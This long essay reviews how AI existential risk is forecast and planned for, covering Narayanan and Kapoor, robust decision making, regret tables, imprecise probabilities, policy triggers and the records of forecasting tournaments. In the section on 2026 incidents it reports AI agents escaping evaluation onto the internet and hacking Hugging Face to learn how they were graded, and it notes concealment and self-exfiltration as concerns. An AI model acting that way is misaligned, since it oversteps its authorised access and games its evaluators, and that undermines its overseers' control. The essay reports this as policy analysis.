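In the 2024 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor went further and wrote that restricting AI development is unnecessary and likely to increase existential risk. In the sharpest comment on the essay, a reader asked how anyone could know this if the risk is so hard to estimate, and suggested that good policies should also do more good than harm if the risk is high.

The reader is right that if no method can distinguish a 1% risk from a 0.01% risk, no method can show that 0.01% is the better estimate. This is consistent with Narayanan and Kapoor's statements that existing estimates may be vast overestimates and that "we just can't know for sure". Their claim that restrictions would backfire needs its own evidence, which they promised for a later essay.

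The test they propose for policies isn't neutral either. Suppose that safety inspections cost 10 units, bring 9 units of ordinary benefits such as fewer software faults, and would avert a loss of 1,000 units in a future where AI is dangerous. The policy fails their test because it loses 1 unit if the risk is negligible. But it would be worthwhile if the probability of that future were above 0.1%. Someone who rejects the policy because it fails the test is treating the probability as lower than that, whether or not they state a number.

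Their wider view also depends on a disputed reference class, since it compares AI with electricity. *ai is not normal technology* grants that Narayanan and Kapoor may be closer to right than wrong about the labour market of 2035, but argues that it matters more whether AI could be more transformative than earlier technologies. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes six of their theses, including that advanced AI will spread slowly and that people can control it without first aligning it. If reference classes for AI are too weak to support a 10% risk estimate, they are also too weak to support confidence that AI will develop and spread as electricity did.

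### Unstated assumptions in the research literature

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), of the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology and the University of Fribourg, examined whether academic papers do better than blogs and surveys. They searched two databases of peer-reviewed work in September 2024, found 188 distinct publications on AI and existential risk, and kept the 81 that dealt with the subject in depth. At least two of the three read each paper.

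Almost none of the 81 papers stated the background conditions for its predictions, such as investment, access to chips, data centres or the political climate. Most treated AI as something that grows more capable by itself. Thorstad's paper on the limits to growth was an exception. Calculations of probabilities and dates were very common. One paper estimated that a certain kind of AI system could reduce the chance of catastrophe to about 0.05%. Bareis and colleagues argue that such figures seem objective in a way that careful description does not, and that a claim to reduce the risk of disaster by some percentage is also an implicit demand for action.

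This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's suspicion of numbers, with some limits. Bareis and colleagues are openly hostile to much of this literature, and another team might have read the same papers more generously. They also considered only work in the two databases, and much of the detailed forecasting appears elsewhere. The AI Futures Model, for instance, does account for chips and training time. An unstated assumption can also bias an estimate in either direction. Ignoring a chip shortage may make the predicted date of AGI too early, and ignoring a surge of investment may make it too late.

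### The position after the incidents of 2026

Narayanan and Kapoor have revised parts of their view since the advances of 2026. In their 2025 guide, they wrote that AI's risks arise from deploying it, not developing it, and that controlling AI without aligning it didn't seem particularly hard. In the summer of 2026, hundreds of OpenAI agents still under evaluation got onto the internet and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, to find out how OpenAI was grading them.

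In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) admit that they paid too little attention to dangers during development and testing, were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and underestimated how quickly AI could improve in fields such as cybersecurity. They now say that controlling AI agents is an unsolved problem. They want companies to be liable for what their agents do, and they call for investment in control methods and for standards on how AI companies govern themselves. In *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (Kapoor et al., 2025), they had already found some agreement on policy with their main opponents.

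They also think the incidents support one of their central claims, that AI develops continuously enough for people to see trouble coming. The agents misbehaved visibly while they were still far from causing serious harm, they were bad at hiding what they had done, and the public reacted fiercely. This is fair evidence about those agents but weaker evidence about later ones, because a system that is good at hiding its actions would produce fewer visible incidents.

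None of this requires a probability of extinction, and in that respect their approach hasn't changed. They favour urgent action on cybersecurity because there is "enough evidence" that AI might soon make attacks widespread. That is still a verbal judgement of likelihood, but it starts from events that investigators can examine. The incidents also provide a record of small cases, which was part of what made the asteroid calculation possible. Researchers can now begin to count how often agents escape their restrictions. They still lack a theory of how much rarer incidents become as they grow more serious, so they can't yet use the count to calculate the odds of a catastrophe.

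A larger revision could come from AI that improves itself. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July keynote to machine learning researchers, Narayanan (2026) said that the comparison with earlier technologies holds "unless and until" some discontinuity occurs, and named recursive self-improvement as a possible cause. Narayanan took the possibility seriously but was not very worried about it. In November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* a research organisation that will gather evidence on self-improvement, how fast AI spreads and what slows its effects. They still expect people and organisations to change more slowly than the technology. Five days before that announcement, METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed, mostly because of AI. The estimate is directly relevant to self-improvement, but the slow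 institutions that Narayanan and Kapoor describe could still hold back a faster laboratory.

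## The case for planning without an agreed probability

Sarma and colleagues think governments can prepare for AGI without knowing when it will arrive, much as a coastal town can build a sea wall without knowing the year of the next great storm. They would have officials spend less time asking about the arrival date and more time asking how to prepare for a range of futures. Military planners already plan for a war over Taiwan, even though they may disagree about how likely it is.

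*Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) argues that public agencies can't rely on any single forecast of AI progress through 2030. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) reports a discussion in which estimates of when AGI will arrive varied widely, but several participants still saw a case for early, precautionary planning. Part of their reason was that experts' estimates of the time left until AGI had been getting shorter. So they do use forecasts, but they don't think everyone has to accept the same one before a government can act.

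Sarma and colleagues also want forecasters to answer more useful questions, such as how a given investment or diplomatic agreement would change the pace of AI progress.

### How robust decision making works

The best-developed method for planning without an agreed probability is robust decision making. Lempert and Popper trace it to RAND in the early 1990s, when they were working separately on climate change and on eastern Europe's move from communism to market economies, and their colleague Steve Bankes was studying how imperfect computer models could inform policy. In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003) used the method to examine how the world could combine economic growth with a healthy environment during the 21st century.

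Robust decision making starts with the policies, whereas a conventional analysis starts with the best available forecast and finds the best policy for it. Analysts list the options, the facts nobody can be sure of and the outcomes people care about. A computer then simulates each policy in hundreds or thousands of futures, each with different assumptions. The analysts look for the futures in which a policy fails, work out what they have in common, revise the policy and test it again. The revision often adds a trigger, an observable event agreed in advance as the signal to reconsider or change policy.

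Planners without an agreed probability can measure a policy's failure by its regret, which is how much worse it does in a given future than the best policy for that future. A policy that loses 50 units has zero regret if every alternative would have lost at least as much.

Lempert and colleagues first tested 16 fixed policies, which cut pollution per unit of economic output at various rates in rich and poor countries. Each failed badly in many futures. One mild policy did well in three scenarios based on work by the Global Scenario Group, a sustainability research team, but failed in futures that were only slightly different. Testing an AI policy against three or four scenarios is likely to run into the same problem.

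The team then tried setting a pollution milestone for 2010 and adjusting policy every year to reach it. A computer search found a future in which cutting pollution in poor countries cost about ten times as much as it had in the past, so insisting on the milestone wrecked their economies. In the next version, governments would relax the milestone if the yearly cost went above 1% of GDP. This policy did better, but the search still found failures, including a future in which pollution led to waves of deadly epidemics.

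The team brought in probabilities only at this point. The safety-valve policy had high regret in 51 of 2,278 simulated futures. They calculated that it was still a better choice than the best alternative unless each of those 51 futures was nearly ten times as likely as each of the others. At odds of ten to one, the 51 futures would have a combined probability of about 19%. Two people who put that probability at 2% and 15% could therefore choose the same policy without settling their disagreement.

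*Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) describes how a water agency in Southern California used the method. The agency's long-range plan cost at least 20% more than expected in about 120 of 200 simulated futures. Costs ran that high when three things happened together: rainfall dropped by a tenth or more, less of the rain reached underground reserves, and climate change affected imported water more than expected. RAND then simulated the same plan with a review every five years, in which the agency would compare projected supply with projected demand and act if the gap had grown too large. The review cut the number of high-cost futures to about 30, and even customers who doubted climate change could support a plan that included it.

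Water planners, though, have good models of how rain turns into water supply. Nobody has a comparable model of how a policy changes AI's effects on the world, and Sarma and colleagues sort policies by judgement instead. The method's success in water planning is therefore only modest evidence that it will work for AGI.

### A regret table for AGI

An invented example with three policies and three futures illustrates the reasoning. Each cell gives the loss, with the regret in brackets.

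| Policy | AGI in 2028 | AGI in 2040 | No AGI before 2060 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 100 (70) | 30 (15) | 0 (0) | 70 |
| Prepare | 50 (20) | 15 (0) | 5 (5) | 20 |
| Halt | 30 (0) | 20 (5) | 40 (40) | 40 |

The minimax regret rule selects the policy whose largest regret is smallest, which here is preparing. The rule doesn't require an estimate of how likely each future is.

But someone still had to estimate how bad each outcome would be. Suppose AGI in 2028 would cause losses of 1,000 units after waiting, 600 after preparing and 300 after a halt. The largest regret is then 700 for waiting, 300 for preparing and 40 for halting, so the method favors halting. People who accept Yudkowsky and Soares's argument would choose numbers more like these. A much smaller change to the original table would also favor halting. Preparing only has to be more than 40 units worse than halting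 if AGI arrives in 2028, and in the original table it is 20 units worse.

We can also calculate which probabilities would justify each choice. Suppose the two later futures are equally likely. With the original losses, preparing has the lowest expected loss as long as the chance of AGI in 2028 is below 50%, so people with very different timelines can agree on it. With the larger losses, that chance must be below about 6%. Many forecasters would disagree about whether it is that low, so the choice would again depend on whose forecast is used.

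### Probabilities hidden in the choice of futures

Mogensen and Thorstad (2022) ask in *Tough enough?* whether robust planning seems sensible only because people rely on probabilities they claim not to use. The regret table gives some reason to suspect this.

The version with the larger losses could also include a future in which AGI arrives in 2028 because another country ignores the halt. If the losses in that future are 1,000 for waiting, 600 for preparing and 950 for halting, the largest regret for halting rises to 350. The largest regret for preparing stays at 300, so the rule again selects preparing. The rule gives this future the same weight whether its probability is one in two or one in a million. An analyst who leaves it out is in effect treating its probability as zero.

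The rule's choice also depends on which policies are listed. If the original table also included a policy of destroying the most advanced AI chips, with losses of 5, 60 and 60, the rule would not select it, because its largest regret is 60. But its low loss in the 2028 future would increase the other policies' regret in that future. The largest regret for preparing would rise to 45 while the largest for halting stayed at 40, so the rule would select halting, even though the losses for both policies are unchanged.

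Lempert and colleagues note that minimax regret can overreact to unlikely disasters, and that people can manipulate the result by misstating their views. They therefore look for policies with small regret in most futures and show decision-makers the exceptions. But failing in 51 of 2,278 futures means little unless we know how likely those 51 are, and an analyst could change the count by simulating more futures of one kind. Even the ten-to-one calculation treats the 51 as equally likely.

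They propose starting with too many futures rather than too few, having a computer search for the damaging ones, and asking people with different views to suggest surprises. People then need to argue only about whether the few futures that would change the decision are plausible. That argument is still about probability, but it is much smaller than one about the whole forecast.

A dispute over terrorism insurance shows why planning without an agreed probability can help. In 2007 the US Congress was deciding whether to renew a federal guarantee for insurers. Two government agencies calculated that renewal would cost taxpayers money, but they had assumed that Congress would pay nothing to uninsured owners after a large attack. RAND varied 17 assumptions and found that the one about compensation and the likelihood of a large attack mattered most. Lempert and colleagues report that almost any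 other assumption about compensation would have reversed the agencies' conclusion.

### When a credence is a range

A planner can also use probabilities without treating them as precise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares one person's beliefs to a committee in which each member has one exact credence.

The usual example is an urn of 90 marbles, of which 30 are red and the rest are blue or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, which suggests they think red is more likely. But many of the same people would rather bet on "not red" than on "not blue", which suggests the reverse. No single set of probabilities fits both choices, but a range from zero to two thirds for the chance of blue does, because these people prefer bets whose odds they know.

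The decision is difficult when the range includes the probability at which the best choice changes. The adviser in the earlier example put the chance of a 1,000-unit catastrophe between 2% and 30%, and the ban, which costs 100 units, is worthwhile only above 10%. A half-measure would cost 60 units and remove half the risk. *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* (Troffaes, 2007) compares several rules for such cases, and the rules give different answers.

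| Rule | Which policies it allows | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Γ-maximin | The one with the best expected result when each policy faces its worst probability | Ban |
| Γ-maximax | The one with the best expected result when each policy faces its most favourable probability | No action |
| E-admissibility | Any that is best for at least one probability in the range | Ban or no action |
| Maximality | Any that no single alternative beats at every probability in the range | All three |

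The half-measure is never the best choice, because the ban is better whenever the probability is above 8% and doing nothing is better whenever it is below 12%. But neither is better across the whole range, so maximality allows the half-measure.

A range represents weak evidence more accurately than a single number, but the official still has to choose a decision rule. In this example, the first rule leads to the same choice as being sure of 30%, the second to the same choice as being sure of 2%, and the other two don't determine a choice. Seamus Bradley defends imprecise probabilities in a doctoral thesis but came to largely negative conclusions about using them for decisions, because choosing under such severe uncertainty is inevitably difficult.

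The philosopher Adam Elga raised another problem, using two bets on a coin that may be biased in either direction. The first bet loses 10 on heads and wins 15 on tails. The second wins 15 on heads and loses 10 on tails, so taking both guarantees a gain of 5. But a person with no idea how biased the coin is could reasonably refuse each bet on its own and miss that gain. Some decision rules avoid this by considering the two bets together. Governments could likewise consider preparations for early and late AGI together, since two policies that each look doubtful alone may hedge against each other.

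Ranges also affect what a planner can learn from a trigger. Suppose officials see evidence that is four times as likely if the catastrophe is coming as if it is not. A range of 2% to 30% then rises to roughly 7.5% to 63%, which still includes 10%. Evidence about five and a half times as likely would move the whole range above 10%, and all four rules would then recommend the ban. Officials could agree in advance to treat evidence that strong as their trigger.

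Planners can use a range of probabilities instead of a single agreed one, but they need some agreement about which probabilities are unreasonable. A range that runs from 0% to 100% will stay that wide after any amount of evidence, a problem philosophers call belief inertia. Planners who started with that range because they had no idea how likely a catastrophe was could therefore never learn anything about its likelihood from their own triggers.

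### Which policies depend on dates

Sarma and colleagues think some investments make sense whether AGI arrives in 2030, in 2050 or by a method that nobody uses today, because those investments don't rely on a particular technology succeeding. They think governments should hire technical experts, learn to test AI systems, track what those systems can do, and set up forums where countries can coordinate.

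Other policies depend on when AGI will arrive. Strict near-term safety requirements make sense if AGI is close, and a wait-and-see approach to jobs makes sense if it is far away. Sarma and colleagues want officials to state their assumptions about timing openly and revisit them as evidence comes in. They also time each policy according to its subject.

| Policy area | What should set the timing | Reason |
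|---|---|---|
| Safety and security | Demonstrated capabilities | An AI that can help design a pathogen is a concern before anyone sells it |
| Innovation | No trigger, just steady support | Research, training and construction take years, and stopping and restarting them is expensive |
| Jobs and wages | Observed effects on employment, pay and productivity | Governments can measure these and respond in proportion |

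The approach in the last row works only if disruption takes years. If AI quickly automated a large share of office work, there might be no comparable jobs to retrain for. Sarma and colleagues recognise this, and point out that better unemployment insurance and portable benefits take years to legislate and organise. Governments would have to build these systems in advance and use job losses only as the signal to activate them.

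The same thinking can guide national strategy. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* that the United States should focus on avoiding strategic disaster on the way to AGI, however AGI develops, and on keeping its long-term options open. Their strategy doesn't depend on winning the race to AGI or slowing it down.

### Tripwires and commitments

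Sarma and colleagues give two examples of triggers: AI completing several-week software projects on its own, and AI automating more than half of AI research. Either should make officials revise any plan that assumes AGI is a long way off.

The first example shows how much the wording of a trigger matters. If a two-week project is 80 hours of work, then on the fast trend in time horizons, AI would complete such projects 50% of the time by about November 2026, but 80% of the time only by the summer of 2027. Unless officials choose a success rate in advance, they could spend eight months arguing over whether the trigger had been met. They would also need enough tasks of that length to measure the success rate, which METR lacked in the spring.

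Sarma and colleagues doubt that any such event should set off an automatic response. AI has already passed professional exams and beaten tests that were expected to stay difficult for years, and no single milestone dramatically changed policy. They expect people to keep disagreeing about what a milestone means when it arrives, and they think the right response will depend on circumstances nobody can foresee. They therefore want indicators to guide continuing assessment without committing anyone to a response.

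The weakness of this approach is that an assessment can always end in a decision to do nothing. Mengesha (2026) calls for firmer commitments in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already have policies that require stronger safeguards when a model reaches certain capabilities, but each company's triggers are internal and cover one kind of hazard at a time. For example, Mengesha finds no explicit trigger for a model that copies itself out of the company's control but can't improve itself.

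Mengesha proposes a public registry of plans for such cases. AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each state what they would do, at what threshold and with what resources. A participant that failed to act when its own threshold was reached could lose a bond. These organisations could disagree about how likely an event is and still tell one another how they would respond.

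Some experimental evidence supports sharing plans. In games modelled on climate change, players invest much less in preventing a disaster when they don't know where the dangerous threshold lies, even if they would prefer to cooperate. Mengesha attributes this to doubt about what the others will do, which a registry could reduce. But firms often prefer to keep their options open, so they have a reason to file vague plans. Triggers can also raise false alarms, which damage trust and create pressure to relax the rules, or fail to go off when they should, which lets harm build up.

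### Triggers that come too late

A trigger also has to leave enough time to act, which is difficult when AI improves exponentially. Suppose a safeguard takes two years to build and has to be ready when AI can complete month-long tasks, or about 167 hours of work. On the fast trend, the length of tasks AI can complete doubles about seven times in two years, so the trigger has to be set at roughly 80 minutes, a level GPT-5 had already passed. On the slow trend, it could be set at about 15 hours.

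Officials therefore can't choose a trigger without some forecast of how fast AI will improve, even if they never forecast the date of AGI. They can allow for the fast trend by choosing a low threshold, but they will then get more false alarms.

Outsiders may also learn about a new capability months after the company that built it does. Sarma and colleagues want governments to have trusted access to AI systems before release, and companies to track how much of their research is done by AI. They want those monitoring AI to follow several indicators in real time, because annual assessments would be too slow if AI changes quickly in the late 2020s.

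Closer monitoring helps most with gradual change. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) warns that policymakers should also expect abrupt changes that spread quickly through connected systems. Sarma and colleagues want monitors that can detect these changes, but detection may not give governments advance warning. Without it, they would have to respond with whatever they had already prepared.

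### Preparations that take too long

If AGI is very close, even preparations that begin today may not be ready in time. The regret table assumed that preparing would cut the loss from AGI in 2028 from 100 units to 50. If the preparations came too late to help at all, the loss would be 105, because the government would have spent 5 units on them. The largest regret for preparing would then be 75, slightly worse than for waiting, and halting would become the best choice. Preparing remains the best choice only if it brings the 2028 loss below 70, which means delivering more than 60% of the benefit the table assumed.

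Sarma and colleagues acknowledge that many of the recommended preparations may not be ready in time if human-level AI arrives between 2026 and 2029, as some leaders of AI companies expect. They therefore propose starting immediately with the quickest measures. Negele (2025), in *Europe and the geopolitics of AGI*, similarly calls for a European report on preparedness, ideally within six months, because AGI may be near.

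Some measures can be sped up much more than others. A government can commission a report or hire a few specialists in months, but it can't create a new benefits system that fast. If AGI may be only a year or two away, planners need measures that work quickly or that give slower ones time to take effect. Governments could prepare for a halt to AI development without starting one, by passing the necessary laws, working out how to check compliance and negotiating with other countries. This would cost far less than a halt if AGI turned out to be decades away. But the preparations would help only if the trigger for a halt was met early enough and governments were willing to act on it.

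## Does a good record on near-term questions carry over to AGI?

Planners who never forecast the date of AGI still need some estimate of how fast AI will improve, so they have to decide whose estimates to trust. An obvious test is who has been right so far. People have published dates for human-level AI since the 1950s, and since 2022 experts and superforecasters have answered large sets of precisely worded questions, some of which can now be checked. Most of them underestimated how fast AI would progress. That is useful evidence about dates, but it is much harder to say whether it is also evidence about loss of dominance.

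### An error in a well-known study

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, compared 95 predictions from a database that goes back to 1950 and found that experts and non-experts gave similar timelines for human-level AI. Of the 62 expert predictions, 21 placed it 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 others. Fifteen predictions that had already failed followed much the same pattern. Most of the predicted dates had not yet passed, so the study could not show which group was more accurate. But if experts make the same guesses as non-experts after decades of research, the research probably isn't helping them predict when AI will arrive.

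The comparison rested on a spreadsheet error. In *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, Grace (2016) noticed that the data had no column for expertise. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column that recorded how each person reached the prediction, in which "expert authority" was one of eight options. As a result, the futurist Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Rodney Brooks each appeared on both sides of the comparison. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, and Armstrong regrouped the predictions by who had made them.

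| Who made the prediction | Share placing AI 10 to 25 years ahead | Share placing it more than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

The groups differ, although the data are very sparse. But people who expect AGI soon are more likely to choose to work on it, so the difference doesn't show that the AGI researchers knew more.

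Two of the reasons for doubt still hold. First, AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* points out that old predictions differ by about a century, so many must be wrong, although their overall distribution might still be informative. Second, research on expertise finds that experts do well on repetitive tasks where they soon learn whether they were right. AGI forecasters get no such feedback because they have never seen AGI arrive.

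Armstrong and Sotala add that people are fairly good at predicting the results of steady work and very poor at predicting insights. As an example, they say nobody could predict when the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical problem from 1859, would be proved. They recommend that forecasters predict steps on the way to AGI, so that others can check the predictions within a few years.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

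The largest attempt to do this ran from June to October 2022. In it, 169 experts and superforecasters answered questions about AI, nuclear weapons and pandemics, argued in teams, and wrote down their reasons. The Forecasting Research Institute paid for accuracy and gave prizes for persuasive reasoning (*Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*).

It couldn't pay for accuracy on questions about 2100, so it used reciprocal scoring, which pays forecasters for accurately predicting other participants' forecasts. The hope is that people who understand everyone's arguments well enough to do this are also better at forecasting the events themselves.

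In Hadshar's summary of the AI results, written with the institute, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would reduce humanity to fewer than 5,000 people by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. For a catastrophe in which AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, the figures were 12% and 2.13%. Few people changed their minds in four months of argument, though the institute paid them to persuade one another.

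Reciprocal scores don't settle the matter, because a high score may partly measure familiarity with a small community. Superforecasters did better overall because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, many of whom they know and have argued with for years. The two groups were about equally good at predicting the experts. The best-scoring fifth of superforecasters gave a median of 0.088% for extinction, and the best-scoring fifth of AI experts gave 0.24%, but that group of experts had only five people.

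The expert group was also unusual. Commenters on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement noted that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, and that 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where worry about AI is common. People who gave high estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give high estimates for pandemics and nuclear war. This suggests some of the disagreement comes from different general views of how fragile the world is, which new facts about AI might not change.

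The numbers may also depend on the format of the question. When the institute surveyed the public about the odds of extinction, people who answered in the form "1 in X" gave estimates roughly a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. An institute staff member expected the effect to be weaker among the tournament's participants, but nobody had measured it in that group.

The two groups' estimates of the chance of extinction differed by a factor of about eight, but both gave AI the largest share when they divided an extra $10,000 among the different risks, so that choice didn't depend on which group was right.

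### How the first 38 questions turned out

By mid-2025 the Forecasting Research Institute could score 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Its *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to four AI results that later happened. Three were scores on benchmarks of competition problems (MATH), exam questions from many subjects (MMLU), and questions about long texts (QuALITY). The fourth was a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI achieved in July 2025.

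| What happened | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| The score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| The score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| The score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups were surprised, the superforecasters much more so. For a reader who had trusted the groups equally beforehand, each result favours the experts by the ratio of the probabilities the two groups gave it, from about 2 to 1 for QuALITY to almost 4 to 1 for the Olympiad. Multiplying all four ratios gives about 65 to 1, but that overstates the evidence because the results weren't independent; better language models produced all of them. The fair figure is probably much closer to the roughly 3 to 1 from a typical single result.

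The experts' lead also disappears outside AI. Climate experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. The experts also expected machines to remove 0.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, about twice the superforecasters' figure and sixty times the actual one. Experts expected faster progress than superforecasters did in both fields, which put their forecasts closer to the outcome in AI but further from it in climate technology. So the AI experts may have understood their field better, or they may have had the usual optimism of specialists and worked in a field that happened to progress quickly.

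Over all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public. But individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but still not clearly better than the rule. This is partly because many of the questions concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, and a simple rule does well on those.

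Explicit models of AI progress also extend trends, and the tournament is some evidence that this works better than unaided judgement. But the tournament doesn't show which trend to extend or when a trend will break.

### Accuracy and views on long-term risk

The institute had hoped to use short-term accuracy to find out whose views on extinction deserved more weight. But it found almost no relationship between how well participants did on the 38 short-term questions and how worried they were about extinction by 2100.

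A weak link between skill and views on risk could exist without showing up in this result. A score based on 38 questions contains a lot of luck, which pushes any correlation towards zero. Only a few of the questions were about AI, so the score would hardly identify someone who was excellent on AI but mediocre on hydrogen. The result does rule out using the scores we have as an argument for either side. The institute itself calls them limited evidence.

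Other fields also offer little evidence. *Is It So Much to Ask*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites a literature review by Luke Muehlhauser that found no good data on whether people skilled at short-range forecasting can also forecast decades ahead. One commenter on the tournament observed that Samotsvety, a team with strong results in forecasting competitions, gives higher estimates of AI risk than the average superforecaster. This is only a handful of cases that the commenter happened to notice, but it is a reason not to assume that skilled forecasters in general are as unworried as the superforecasters.

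*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that the people most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but ordinary ones for the next few years. The same people overestimated how worried others were. Karger and colleagues think this pattern fits people who seek evidence that confirms their beliefs and feel freer to do so when they won't soon be embarrassed by the outcome.

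The same pattern would appear if the worried participants were right. On their view, AI is fairly harmless until it becomes capable enough to take over, so they would agree with everybody else about the next two years and disagree about 2100. But their errors about other people's views count against them, because the danger of AI doesn't explain why someone would misjudge what colleagues think.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

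The institute's newer project asks questions every month, so its record should grow much faster. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts, chosen as the sort of people a policymaker would consult: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on policy. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public answer the same questions. For most quantities, panelists give a low, a middle and a high estimate, which lets the institute separate each person's uncertainty from disagreement between people. Uncertainty and disagreement each account for about half of the total spread.

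In the early surveys, the differences between professions, including between economists and people in the industry, were hardly larger than chance would produce. Knowing someone's field therefore doesn't help much in deciding whether to trust their forecast dates.

In the panel's June 2026 results, the median forecast for AGI was 2050, assuming that AGI arrives this century. Under the same assumption, the experts gave only a 25% chance that it would arrive by 2039, or about 20% without the assumption.

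That survey also included a question on AI's time horizon at 80% success. The best AI had a horizon of an hour and a half when the survey opened on April 20. Before it closed, the Mythos preview reached three hours, nearly matching the 3.4 hours that experts forecast for the end of the year. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert expected the horizon to reach eight hours around 2030, and the median superforecaster around 2028. Going from three hours to eight is only 1.4 doublings, which would take less than five months on the fast trend and less than ten on the slow one.

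Not every question on the panel will be a good test of such forecasts. The one about "slow", "moderate" and "rapid" progress asks what share of panelists will pick each scenario in 2030, so a panelist's answer doesn't show how likely they think each scenario is. The institute first misreported the results of this question, and its correction doesn't fix this problem. Suppose a panelist gives rapid progress a 25% chance, and expects 90% of colleagues to recognise it if it happens and 10% to pick it anyway if it doesn't. The expected share is 0.25 × 90% + 0.75 × 10%, or 30%. A panelist who is certain that progress will be ambiguous, and that 30% of colleagues will call it rapid, gives the same answer, so we can't infer either person's beliefs about AI from the 30%. A panelist could also score well in 2030 by understanding their colleagues better than they understand the technology.

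### What forecasters missed in 2025 and 2026

In October, Todd (2026) checked eighteen months of forecasts, including Todd's own, in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. The clearest example is FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. In 2025, the panel's median expert expected AI to score 75% by 2030, and the median member of the public expected 50%. Todd expected 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. AI had reached 94% by September 2026.

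Research mathematics surprised people even more. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI solving an unsolved problem such as a Millennium Prize problem was about 2054. (There were seven of these, each with a million-dollar prize, and people had solved one.) In September 2026, less than two years after the survey, OpenAI published an AI's computer-checked solution to another, the Navier–Stokes problem about how fluids flow. Todd had given such a result a 7% chance by the end of 2027, partly from a belief that solving hard problems with known answers was very different from having new ideas.

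Scores for such misses can mislead. In 2025 the panel's median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem, or help substantially, by 2040. That forecast now gets a respectable Brier score of 0.16, while Todd's 7% gets 0.86. Yet Todd and the experts may have had similar views about timing, because Todd's deadline was much nearer and theirs left fourteen years to spare. A forecaster who always chooses distant deadlines can build a decent record while consistently misjudging how soon things will happen.

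AI companies' revenue also grew faster than most people expected. Superforecasters thought OpenAI and Anthropic would reach a combined annual revenue rate of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion by July. Most forecasters were right, though, that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or economic growth. They underestimated its use at work only slightly, expecting AI to assist with 4% of tasks by the end of 2025, when the figure was 5.7%.

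Other forecasts for 2025 were better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that the median respondent in one survey expected a FrontierMath score of 40% by the end of that year, and the actual score was 40.7%. Respondents underestimated progress in cybersecurity by 20 percentage points. They overestimated it on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software, where they expected 88% and AI reached 81%. People who followed the field closely could sometimes forecast a year ahead quite well, while the worst errors came from people forecasting several years ahead.

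Todd identifies two mistakes behind the slow forecasts. First, AI began improving faster in 2024, and many people, unsure whether this would last, guessed a rate between the old trend and the new one. Second, they misread how benchmark scores grow. When progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%, so a low score can become a high one much sooner than it seems.

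This evidence is probably reason to bring the panel's AGI date forward by a good deal, but the benchmarks can't show by how much. On FrontierMath, AI made in a little over one year the progress that the median expert had expected to take more than five, so it moved over four times as fast as expected. If the experts have made the same mistake about AGI, the 24 years from now to 2050 shrink to about five, which gives 2031. If they are as accurate about AGI as they were about employment, 2050 needs no correction. The 2031 figure relies on AGI being more like a mathematics test than it is, since AGI on the panel's definition has to do the non-physical work of every such occupation at a competitive price. But being able to do all that work is still a capability, and the forecasts of capabilities have been too slow.

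Forecasters have repeatedly revised their estimates in the same direction, which is another reason to think the dates are still too late. Someone who has already taken all the evidence into account should be about as likely to move a forecast later as earlier. But the big surveys of researchers gave earlier dates in 2023 than before, and between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026 the panel's experts and superforecasters both raised their estimates of AI's impact by 2040, the superforecasters by about twice as much. Such a pattern can come from a series of real surprises, but it can also mean that forecasters are accepting the evidence only gradually.

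### Grading the bold forecasters

Todd concludes from the review that anyone who had heard AI company leaders promise something in six months, and expected it in six to eighteen, would have done pretty well. That judgement applies to the leaders as a group, and individual leaders have been badly wrong. In December 2024, for example, Elon Musk thought it increasingly likely that AI would surpass the intelligence of any single human by the end of 2025.

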